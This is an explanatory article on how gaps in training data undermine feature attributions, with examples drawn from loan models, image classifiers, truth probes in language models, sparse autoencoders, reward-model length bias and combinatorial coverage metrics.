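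A direct way to learn what happens if the applicant borrows another 1,000 is to enter the new debt and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many such runs are enough to find out whether a model responds to a feature. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature, and that it changes by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ. The output can't return to its original value immediately, so it must differ from that value over a stretch of about 2ε/L, unless the change is near the edge of the range. The probability that n randomly chosen values all miss this stretch is then at most

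(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs would have about a 92% chance of finding the change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten features and the same values of L, ε and δ, Bilodeau and colleagues give about 20,000 runs, which is still practical for many models. These runs show how the model behaves, but if they use feature combinations missing from the training data, they do not show whether its predictions are right.

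### Artefacts missing from the image

An attribution map divides the model's prediction for a test image among the image's pixels. If the model made an error because the image *lacked* an artefact, the map has no artefact to highlight. At best it could highlight the place where the artefact would have been, and a person would see only grass or sky there.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this with a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, but not to the test images. The network learned to use the square, so it often classified test images of sheep as cows. For one such image, the standard method Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. Someone who saw this map might conclude that the network had used the right part of the image and misclassified the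 sheep because of how the animal looked.

Bacha and George instead trace the prediction to parts of the training images. They first calculate how the network's weights would change after a small training step on the test image, and compare this with the change for each training image:

similarity = cos(∇L(test image), ∇L(training image)).

The method compares two images by the similarity between their gradients of the network's error with respect to its weights. If the similarity is positive, training on one image also reduces the error on the other. The method then calculates how sensitive this similarity is to each pixel of the training image, which gives a map of the training image rather than the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square. A developer who saw this could check the training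 data and find that it had no cows with a red square.

The sheep is only one example, but Bacha and George also tested the method on 1,000 pairs of training and test images. They kept the 10% of pixels that the method ranked highest in the training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one more step on the altered image. This reduced the error on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10% of pixels, so the method finds pixels that matter more than random ones.

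In another experiment, they varied the share of dog training images with a patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network mistook ships with the patch for dogs more often, and more of the most important pixels in the maps of influential training images fell inside the patch. We would expect this if the method detects reliance, but the maps may highlight the patch more often just because more training images have one. A comparison like the one in *Feature salience*, with the patch equally common on dogs and ships, would help separate these explanations.

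### From a highlight to a test

Attributions have nevertheless helped people find real artefacts, such as the watermark in the horse images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In the COVID-19 study, attribution maps highlighted the side markers, and swapping the markers confirmed that the network used them.

The swap was much stronger evidence than the map, but the map helped identify what to swap. An image has thousands of pixels, so nobody can try every possible edit, and a map that highlights a real artefact can save a lot of work even if it also highlights harmless ones. We can't judge how reliable the maps are as a guide from these published successes, because we don't know how many highlights turned out to be false leads.

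Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before relying on an attribution method: developers train a model that must use a known artefact and check that the method highlights it. The watermark results suggest also training a second model that has no reason to use the artefact. If the method highlights the artefact equally strongly for both, a highlight in the real model is very little evidence that the model relies on the artefact.

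Researchers can also look for suspicious features in the training data without computing attributions, as Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) do for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. A language model proposes simple patterns in the text, such as the presence of a particular word, and statistical tests keep those that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86). To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, the researchers have a language model remove it from examples while keeping the meaning, then measure how the prediction changes.

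The edits confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for the classifier BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, a similar classifier trained on the same dataset, so the training data alone would not have shown which patterns each model used. However, when a text contains several patterns, the method removes them together by default, so it can attribute a change to the wrong pattern.

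## Does the problem arise for features inside language models?

The features so far have been properties of a model's input, such as a missed payment or a patch of an image. Researchers also attribute outputs to features inside a network, such as a pattern in its internal numbers that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Missing combinations cause the same problem for these features. The relevant combinations are often missing from the few thousand sentences that researchers use to look for the feature, rather than from the language model's own training data.

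### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per token in each. A token's activations can also carry information about earlier tokens, so researchers who study whole statements usually look at the last token's activations.

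A direction assigns a weight to each activation. If we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results, we get a score for how far the activations lie along that direction. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0.

A probe is a simple classifier that finds a direction for a property chosen in advance. Researchers run the language model on labelled examples, record its activations and fit the classifier to them, without changing the language model itself. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the formula

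log-odds that a statement is true = Σⱼ wⱼ × (hⱼ − h̄ⱼ),

where hⱼ is the statement's activation number j, h̄ⱼ is the average of that activation over the probe's training statements, and wⱼ is its weight. Each term is a weight times a difference from an average, which is how we calculated attributions in the additive loan model. A probe therefore provides an attribution over internal features, because it divides the evidence that a statement is true among 4,096 activations.

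The probe's training set can't determine all these weights. Poulis and colleagues trained one of their probes on 1,116 statements about which country a city is in. With 4,096 weights and 1,116 statements, there are at least 2,980 independent ways to change the weights without changing the prediction for any training statement. In the lender example there was one such change, because the columns for missed payments and reminder letters always agreed. Here too, a penalty on large weights helps determine which solution training finds.

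The language model's training data probably includes a huge number of sentences with the word "not", but this doesn't help the probe if none of the probe's own training statements contain it.

### A probe for truth

Suppose we train a probe to recognise true statements, using affirmative statements about cities (those without a negation such as "not"). Suppose also that the activations contain two signals. The truth signal is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The match signal is +1 if the city is in the country that the statement names and −1 if it isn't, regardless of any negation.

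| Statement | Truth | Match | Probe with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Probe with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 | +0.4 |

The two signals are equal for affirmative statements and opposite for negated ones. If a probe weights truth by a and match by b, its output is (a + b) × truth for an affirmative statement and (a − b) × truth for a negated one. Any weights that add up to 1 produce the same outputs on the training statements.

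On negated statements, the probe with equal weights always outputs 0, so it does no better than chance. The probe with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives the true statement a negative score and the false one a positive score. Testing either probe on new affirmative statements would reveal no errors. If we add negated statements to the training set with the same target outputs of +1 and −1, the weights must also satisfy a − b = 1, and the only solution is a = 1 and b = 0.

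Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that real language models contain two signals of this kind. They approximate the activations for a statement as

average for the topic + truth × g + truth × polarity × m,

where polarity is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and g and m are directions. Truth times polarity is the same as our match signal.

We can use this formula to work out what a simple probe would do. One common method takes the average activations for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones. On affirmative statements, this gives 2(g + m). The corresponding difference for negated statements is 2(g − m), so the probe ranks them correctly only if

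(g + m) · (g − m) = |g|² − |m|²

is positive, where |g|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in g. The result depends on which signal is stronger in the activations. If g and m are perpendicular and m is 1.5 times as long as g, the probe relies on truth and match in the ratio 1 to 2.25. These are weights of about 0.3 and 0.7, so the probe gets negated statements backwards.

### Tests on negated statements

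Earlier researchers had found that a probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. To find out why, Bürger and colleagues took statements on six topics, including cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, and made a negated version of each by inserting "not". They estimated g and m from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, using five topics at a time and testing on the sixth.

The direction g separated true from false statements with an AUC close to 1, whether or not they contained a negation. The direction m had an AUC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, so it ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. A single direction trained on affirmative statements about cities also worked for affirmative statements about science, but not for negated statements. Adding negated statements to its training set solved this. Bürger and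 colleagues found a similar pair of directions in several other models, including ones from Google and Mistral.

Gaps other than negation also mattered. After the researchers removed g and m from the activations, a probe trained only on statements about cities could still separate true ones from false ones, but it failed on other topics. The activations therefore contain signals that track truth within one topic but not elsewhere, and a probe trained on a single topic may use them. A change of setting can also cause errors. Logistic regression probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements were 95% accurate on new topics, but only 79% accurate at classifying the model's truthful and untruthful replies in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent asked about termites. A method built on g reached 94% in those scenarios, so the method used to find a probe's direction matters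 as well as the training data.

Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on other affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, it ranked negated statements almost entirely backwards. By the middle layers, the same training set produced a probe that worked well for both kinds of statement.

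The relative strength of the two signals explains this change. At layer 7, m accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and g for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, m faded while g remained. If we treat these shares as |m|² and |g|², the simple probe above would be reversed at layer 7, near chance at layer 12 and correct in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions at layer 12 reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a lasting feature of how it represents truth.

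The signal fades at different depths in different models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a small test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. At layer 14 of 28, a direction fitted to affirmative statements was still reversed on negated ones. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), the reversal persisted two thirds of the way through two base models (language models not yet fine-tuned to act as assistants), OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B.

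| Model | Depth | AUC on negated statements after training on affirmative ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Layers 4–10 of 32 | about 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Layer 14 of 28 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | Two thirds | 0.18 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | Two thirds | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, base | Two thirds | 0.16 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, fine-tuned | Two thirds | 0.98 |

The last four values are converted from d′, a measure of how well two groups are separated, which is zero at chance and negative if the groups are in the wrong order. Laubrock found that d′ rose from −1.28 before fine-tuning to +0.69 afterwards for OLMo 2, and from −1.43 to +3.05 for Apertus. Laubrock used the same training statements before and after, but fitted a new probe to each version of the model.

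### Is the fault in the probe's data or in the model?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the language model is at fault. In eight Llama models, they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In the more capable models, the type of probe made little difference.

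This trend is real but easy to overstate, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success. A probe with an AUC of 0.55 would count, though it would be of little use. They also tested each model at only one layer, and a different layer might have changed the count. For Llama 3.1 8B, the layer was 12 or 13, around the depth where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals to be equally strong.

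More importantly, a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't show whether the model lacks a general truth signal, g, or has one that is weaker than the match signal. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can, because it can find g if g exists. If the model represents only match and polarity, no weighted sum of the two gives the right answer for all four statements about Paris.

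Laubrock's results nearly settle this for the two base models. Probes trained on negated statements separated true from false ones perfectly, even before fine-tuning. Laubrock takes this as evidence that the models represented the truth of negated statements but did not use it in their answers. However, these probes have the original problem in reverse, because in a training set that contains only negated statements, truth is always the opposite of match. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting that a city and country do not belong together. The probe would then supply the negation, and the model would not need to represent it.

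The models' answers provide some further evidence. When asked whether negated statements were true or false, the OLMo 2 base model tended to score "true" higher for true statements than for false ones (d′ = 0.80), so it had at least some information about their truth. The Apertus base model tended to do the opposite (d′ = −0.88). After fine-tuning, both models did well, with d′ values of 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus, the highest possible value in this test.

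What the probe learns therefore depends on both its training data and the model. Affirmative statements give it no reason to prefer truth over match, whatever the model, so the relative strength of the two signals in the model determines which one the probe relies on. Fine-tuning the model can change this even if the probe's data stays the same. A strong truth signal makes the gap in the data less harmful, but finding out whether a particular model has one requires testing negated statements.

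Gaps in a language model's own training data can have a similar effect on its answers. In another experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved its judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its judgments of chat messages. On the chats, its answers followed those of a probe also trained on news texts. Evidently, the features that indicated human writing in the news texts indicated AI writing in casual messages.

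### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Researchers often interpret a neuron without using labels. They run many sentences through the network, collect the ones that activate the neuron most strongly and look for what those sentences have in common. The result depends on which sentences the dataset contains.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Neuron 221 in its final layer seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs when they tested it on questions from Quora. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset alone would have supported a confident but different interpretation of the same neuron.

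To find out how common this is, the researchers examined 25 neurons using four datasets. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

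Finding a pattern is very weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept, because a random direction is just as likely to show one. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest two main reasons. BERT gives similar activations to sentences on similar subjects, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The datasets also occupy separate regions of activation space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset have little to do with those in another. Within the Quora questions, those that strongly activate neuron 221 may nearly always mention songs. To learn whether the neuron responds to songs, we would need sentences that activate it just as strongly but have nothing to do with songs, and the other datasets supply some of these.

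Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. About 27% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% showed one in both. We would expect about 6% if the two datasets were unrelated. In most of the shared cases, however, the trend went the same way in both datasets, which would happen only half the time by chance. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

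### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of features and reconstructs each list of activations from only a few of them. Many researchers prefer these features to single neurons because they are often easier to interpret. But the autoencoder learns them from a particular collection of activations, so what that collection covers affects which features it can find.

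Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*. They took an image model's activations for photographs in ten classes and trained sparse autoencoders on nine of the classes, leaving out tench, a freshwater fish. Combinations of the features learned from the other classes could still partly detect tench.

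Combinations, meaning sets of features that are all active at once, also helped when tench was in the training data. The best single feature had an F1 score of 0.446 for tench, where a score of 1 means a detector finds every tench photograph and nothing else. Five features together scored 0.768.

This is a more hopeful result than the probe's failure on negated statements, but it makes attributions harder to interpret. If a model recognises a tench, an attribution over the autoencoder's features would divide the credit among features whose names researchers chose by looking at photographs of chain saws and the other classes. The names describe where the features were active in those photographs. Zhang and colleagues point out that a set of features can select exactly the right examples from a dataset and still be active for a large range of inputs unlike anything in it.

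A similar problem appeared in a language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. Across 36 autoencoders, only 5% of the features that best represented each first letter of a word closely matched the letter. The feature for "b", for example, was also active for "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens from the same sample but had an F1 score of only 0.55 over the model's whole vocabulary, so the held-out test greatly overstated how well the rule described the feature.

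### Do reward models prefer long answers?

Properties of a whole answer, such as its length or tone, can also be features. Developers often want to know how these affect the scores given by a reward model, which is usually a language model fine-tuned to score the quality of other models' answers. They use the scores to train language models, so if a reward model gives longer answers higher scores just for being longer, the trained model may become wordy.

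If the long answers in the dataset also tend to be more helpful, the difference in average reward between long and short answers combines the effects of length and helpfulness. To separate them, we would need pairs of answers that differ only in length, and a dataset of ordinary answers has few or none.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to create these pairs by rewriting each answer. But the rewriter changes other things too, even when the instructions forbid it. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos. If we compare an original with its rewrite, we measure the effect of the typos along with the effect of the property we chose.

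RATE solves this by rewriting twice. For a long answer, the method first asks for a short version, then asks for a long version of the short one. It compares these two rewrites and ignores the original:

effect of length = reward(rewritten short, then long again) − reward(rewritten short).

The rewriter has corrected the typos in both versions, so they no longer affect the difference. For a short answer, the method works the other way round. Averaging over many answers gives the estimated effect.

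Reber and colleagues demonstrate the correction with film reviews and a property that should not matter, which is whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review received these rewards:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

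Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos across the dataset, the estimates from unedited reviews and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

A second test used a classifier that rates how positive a review is, and this rating should not depend much on length. The reviews were selected so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison then showed a growing effect of length, but RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

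Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't interact with the property under study. The second assumption fails if, for example, typos lower the reward by 2 in short answers but only by 1 in long ones. The effect of length is then 1 point greater for answers with typos than for those without. RATE would give the smaller effect, because both versions it compares are free of typos.

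The first assumption is also harder to accept for length than for an initial vowel. A rewriter has to add something to make an answer longer and remove something to make it shorter. It may add repetition to one answer and useful detail to another, and these could affect the reward differently.

RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did in several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent preference for long answers may be mainly a product of the simple comparison. The developers of one model had tried to remove the length bias of another. By RATE's estimate, they reduced it less than the simple comparison implied, and they may have made the model penalise complex answers. Nobody knows the true effects in these models, so the evidence for the smaller estimates comes from the tests on film reviews, where the researchers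 had good reason to expect an effect near zero.

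## How can an attribution be checked against the data, and what can be done about gaps?

To check an attribution, an analyst needs the training data, the trained model and the settings of the attribution method. The check has five steps:

1. State the claim that the attribution is meant to support, and list the combinations that the claim depends on.
2. Count the training examples with each of these combinations.
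3. Record the hybrid inputs that the attribution method uses, and look for training examples near them.
4. Train other models on the same data, with different random seeds and of different types, and compare their attributions.
5. If possible, obtain real outcomes for the missing combinations and compare them with the model's predictions.

### Stating the claim

The statement that a missed payment raises the risk of default can depend on two combinations or on four.

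| Claim | Combinations needed | In the loan book |
|---|---|---|
| A missed payment raises the risk for employed borrowers | Employed, with and without a missed payment | Both |
| A missed payment raises the risk for self-employed borrowers | Self-employed, with and without a missed payment | Only those without |
| A missed payment raises everyone's log-odds by the same amount | All four | Three |

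A global score makes it harder to see which combinations the claim needs. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, prove that a feature's permutation importance can be a weighted sum of its squared causal effects in different groups. The proof uses the true relationship between the features and the outcome, and assumes positivity and no unmeasured confounders. The permutation importance of a missed payment is 16/3 + v²/9, where v is the model's log-odds for the empty cell, and each term corresponds to one of the two groups. The loans determine only the first term, which comes from employed borrowers. The second term makes up a quarter of the score in the additive model.

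### Counting combinations

The loan book's combinatorial coverage is 4/4 for single values but only 3/4 for pairs, so a histogram of each column can't reveal the gap. A correlation check would probably miss it too, because with a correlation of −0.5, each feature accounts for only 25% of the variance in the other. The variance inflation factor, which many analysts use, is 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 here, below the 5 or 10 at which they usually start to worry.

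A coverage score also doesn't identify which combination is missing, so Asudeh and colleagues look for *maximal uncovered patterns*. A combination is one of these if fewer rows match it than a chosen threshold, but dropping any one of its conditions gives a combination that enough rows match. Suppose the lender has 3,000 loans, 1,000 in each group, and sets the threshold at 30. No loans match "self-employed with a missed payment", but 1,000 match "self-employed" and 1,000 match "missed payment", so the combination is a maximal uncovered pattern. Self-employed people with a missed payment and a high income are missing too, but this follows from the first gap, so they aren't listed separately.

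Asudeh and colleagues applied this to records of 6,889 people from the COMPAS reoffending data, using sex, age group, race and marital status. With a threshold of 10, each feature value had enough rows on its own, but there were still 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved only two features. One of these was widowed Hispanic people. The dataset had only two, and both had offended multiple times.

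The researchers also tested whether a gap of this kind affects predictions. A decision tree predicted reoffending with 76% accuracy overall. When the training data included no Hispanic women, overall accuracy was still 76%, but accuracy on a test group of 20 Hispanic women was below 50%. Accuracy for this group improved as the researchers added up to 80 Hispanic women to the training data, with smaller gains after about 40. Each person in the test group accounts for 5 percentage points of its accuracy, so these results are only a rough guide to how many rows are enough.

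The list of gaps can be very long. Asudeh and colleagues construct a dataset with 20 rows and 20 yes/no features that, by their formula, has 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns, meaning combinations with too few rows that don't fall inside a broader gap. In a more ordinary sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 features, they found several thousand when they required at least 50 rows per combination. Only one of these involved a single feature, and fewer than 40 involved two. An analyst can find these broad gaps first by starting with single values and adding one condition at a time, skipping any combination that falls inside a gap already found.

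### Comparing the training data with new data

The lender needs to know which combinations occur among future applicants but not among past loans. *Set-difference coverage* measures this:

set-difference coverage = (combinations in the new data but not in the training data) / (combinations in the new data).

A value of 0 means the training data contain every combination found in the new data, and 1 means they contain none of them. The lender's applications include all four pairs and its loans include three, so the value is 1/4 for pairs. It is 0/4 for single values. The lender can calculate this without knowing whether the applicants would default.

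In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, the image's brightness, and which of 25 regions the image falls in on a map of similar images. They then split the rotated images by whether any pair of their feature values was missing from the training data.

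| Rotation | Share of pairs that are new | Share of images with a new pair | Accuracy on these images | Accuracy on the other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 1.6% | 81% | 96% |
| 45° | 10% | 17% | 18% | 49% |
| 90° | 9% | 32% | 9% | 21% |

The network did much worse on images with a new pair. The share of such images rose twentyfold between 15° and 90°, while the share of pairs that were new hardly changed. The lender should therefore also count the applicants in the empty cell. The gap matters much more if they are 10% of all applicants than if they are 0.1%, although set-difference coverage is 1/4 in both cases.

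The result also depends on which features the analyst chooses. When Cody and colleagues left out the map regions, they found no correlation between coverage and errors, because loops and brightness hardly change when an image rotates. Their features also included the digit itself, which a user of the network wouldn't know in advance.

Across the rotation angles, accuracy followed the reverse measure more closely. The share of training pairs absent from the rotated images rose from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* also used this reverse measure to compare correctly and incorrectly classified examples in six datasets, and found that its usefulness depended strongly on the dataset. The comparison is also sensitive to the number of errors. In the smallest dataset, a classifier with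 85% accuracy made about five errors per test, and five examples with 13 features can contain at most 390 of the 1,950 possible pairs. Most training pairs would therefore be absent from the misclassified examples, regardless of what caused the errors.

### When there are too many combinations to count

An analyst has to divide a continuous feature into bins before counting combinations. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* used five bins per feature. With 20 such features, there are 4,750 possible pairs of values and 142,500 possible triples, but about 95 trillion complete combinations.

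Coarse bins can hide a gap inside a bin, while fine bins create gaps by chance. If the lender divides income and debt into five bins each, its 3,000 loans average 120 per pair of bins. With 20 bins each, the average is 7.5, well below the threshold of 30.

One alternative is to measure how far an input is from the nearest training example. This detects inputs that are unusual in many ways, but it can miss a single pair of feature values that never occur together in the data. Suppose the lender's 3,000 loans have 18 further yes/no features that are unrelated to the first two, each applying to half of the borrowers. An ordinary new borrower would typically differ from the closest match in two or three of the 20 features. A self-employed borrower with a missed payment would typically differ in three, and so would not stand out. The analyst should still count how often the pairs that the claim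 depends on occur in the training data.

*Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart, 2021) proposes a way to search for gaps involving one chosen feature, such as a missed payment. The analyst trains a classifier to predict this feature from all the others, which gives each borrower an estimated probability, or *propensity*, of having a missed payment. The analyst sorts the borrowers into 100 bins by propensity and looks for bins that contain only borrowers with a missed payment or only borrowers without one. Statistical tests remove bins where this could easily be due to chance. A decision tree then describes the remaining gaps in terms of the original features.

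In the loan book, the propensity is 50% for employed borrowers and 0% for self-employed ones. The 0% bin contains 1,000 borrowers, none of whom has missed a payment. The tree could describe the gap with a single rule, that the borrower is self-employed.

Wolf and colleagues tested the method on a software company's email campaign. They removed some customers from the group that had received the emails, using a rule based on account age and time since the last email. The method found the gap and the tree recovered the rule. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one artificial gap in one dataset. The method can also miss a small excluded group if the classifier doesn't distinguish it, because its members then share a bin with other people.

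### Finding the hybrid inputs

Software that computes marginal Shapley values or LIME attributions repeatedly sends inputs to the model, so an analyst can save these inputs and compare them with the training data. For the self-employed applicant with no missed payment, a marginal Shapley calculation with one background borrower from each group needs ten predictions. One of these predictions, v, is for the empty cell, and it has a considerable effect because employment's attribution is ⅔ + v/6.

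For an employed borrower with no missed payment, none of the predictions is for the empty cell, so that borrower's attributions pass this check despite the gap in the dataset. Checking each attribution separately lets the lender keep those that the gap doesn't affect.

### Training other models

If another model fits the data equally well but gives a different attribution, the data do not determine the attribution. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that the data do determine it, because the models may share an assumption. For the self-employed applicant with no missed payment, every additive model gives employment an attribution of +1.33, whatever the random seed, but when the two decision trees are included, the attributions range from +0.67 to +1.33. In Thackshanaramana's comparison, too, tree-based models agreed with one another much more than with logistic regression.

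The analyst should also check that the models are about equally accurate on held-out data. Otherwise, they may disagree only because one is less accurate.

The lender can also deliberately train two models that disagree about the empty cell. It could make two copies of the training data and add invented self-employed borrowers with a missed payment to each, with all of them defaulting in one copy and none in the other. It would then train a flexible model on each copy. If both models still fit the real loans, the difference between their attributions shows how much those attributions depend on the predictions for the empty cell. The invented borrowers provide no evidence about the true default rate.

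### Withholding explanations when the model is uncertain

Some researchers propose using the model's uncertainty to decide when to withhold an explanation. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in outcomes among similar cases. For self-employed borrowers without a missed payment, aleatoric uncertainty is high because half of them default, but epistemic uncertainty is low because the lender has 1,000 such loans.

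In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) suggest that if epistemic uncertainty is high, a system should withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training. On ten tabular datasets, with three ways of estimating uncertainty, they calculated how strongly aleatoric uncertainty correlated with the instability of SHAP values under small changes to the input. They then removed the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty and recalculated the correlation, expecting it to be stronger.

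The correlation rose in 19 of the 30 comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in four. The largest rise, from −0.31 to 0.52, came from an estimator based on nearby training examples. For the estimator based on disagreement between the trees of a random forest, the correlation fell in five of the ten datasets. These results don't show whether the removed explanations were wrong. Zhu and colleagues address that question with individual examples, such as an unusual glass sample whose values for the two highest-ranked features were far from the rest of the data.

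Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, provide more direct evidence. Their main estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of predictions across the members of an ensemble, such as the trees in a random forest. They trained random forests on three datasets, added random noise at ten strengths to 500 test examples from each, and compared the SHAP feature rankings before and after. They counted an explanation as stable if the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings. They then withheld the half of the explanations with the highest uncertainty. The first column of results below is derived from their other figures.

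| Dataset | Stable explanations, none withheld | Stable explanations, half withheld | Share of all stable explanations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% | 57% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 57% |

Withholding half of the explanations removed nearly all the unstable ones for beans and rice, but also about 40% of the stable ones. For wine, more than a quarter of the remaining explanations were unstable.

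A stable explanation can still be wrong. The additive model's attributions hardly change from one sample of loans to another, but they depend on an untested assumption. Adding a little noise mostly produces inputs close to real examples. Mikriukov and colleagues also tested a change more like a missing combination, shuffling some feature values between examples. Uncertainty was a weaker indicator of instability in this test than in their tests with noise or missing values.

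They also replaced the top-ranked features with their median values to test whether explanations identified the features that the model relied on. The predictions changed more when uncertainty was low. This may be partly because low uncertainty often goes with confident predictions, which have more room to change. The test also has the problem it is supposed to detect, because replacing the values creates hybrid inputs.

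### Can the uncertainty estimate be trusted far from the data?

The models in an ensemble can give similar predictions for a feature combination that is missing from the training data. Mikriukov and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty for logistic regression by training 20 models on random resamples of the data. Suppose the lender does this with its 3,000 loans. The usual approximation for logistic regression gives the following results.

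| Combination | Loans | Average predicted default rate | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, no missed payment | 1,000 | 12% | 1.0 points |
| Self-employed, no missed payment | 1,000 | 50% | 1.6 points |
| Employed, missed payment | 1,000 | 88% | 1.0 points |
| Self-employed, missed payment | 0 | 98% | 0.3 points |

The combination with no data has the *lowest* uncertainty. All the models add the same two effects, and the resulting log-odds of about +4 are so high that small differences between the models hardly change the probability. A lender who withheld the most uncertain explanations would first withhold those for ordinary self-employed borrowers and would still show the one for the missing combination.

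Measuring uncertainty in log-odds would make the missing combination the most uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. This is still far too small, given that the four models' log-odds range from −8 to +4.

A random forest could do much better here if its trees made different assumptions about the empty cell. For example, if half predicted 88% and the other half 50%, the standard deviation would be 19 points. The analyst can test a new type of ensemble by removing a well-covered combination from the training data, retraining, and checking whether the ensemble's uncertainty for that combination rises.

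### Collecting the missing combinations

The most reliable remedy is to collect outcomes for the missing combinations. One new example can help fill more than one gap. For instance, a widowed Hispanic person aged 30 provides the pairs widowed and Hispanic, widowed and aged 20–39, and Hispanic and aged 20–39. Asudeh and colleagues show that finding the smallest sufficient set of new examples is computationally hard, so their method repeatedly chooses the combination that fills the most remaining gaps. A person first supplies rules that exclude impossible or uninteresting combinations. For the COMPAS data, the method suggested five kinds of people who would together cover every remaining missing pair.

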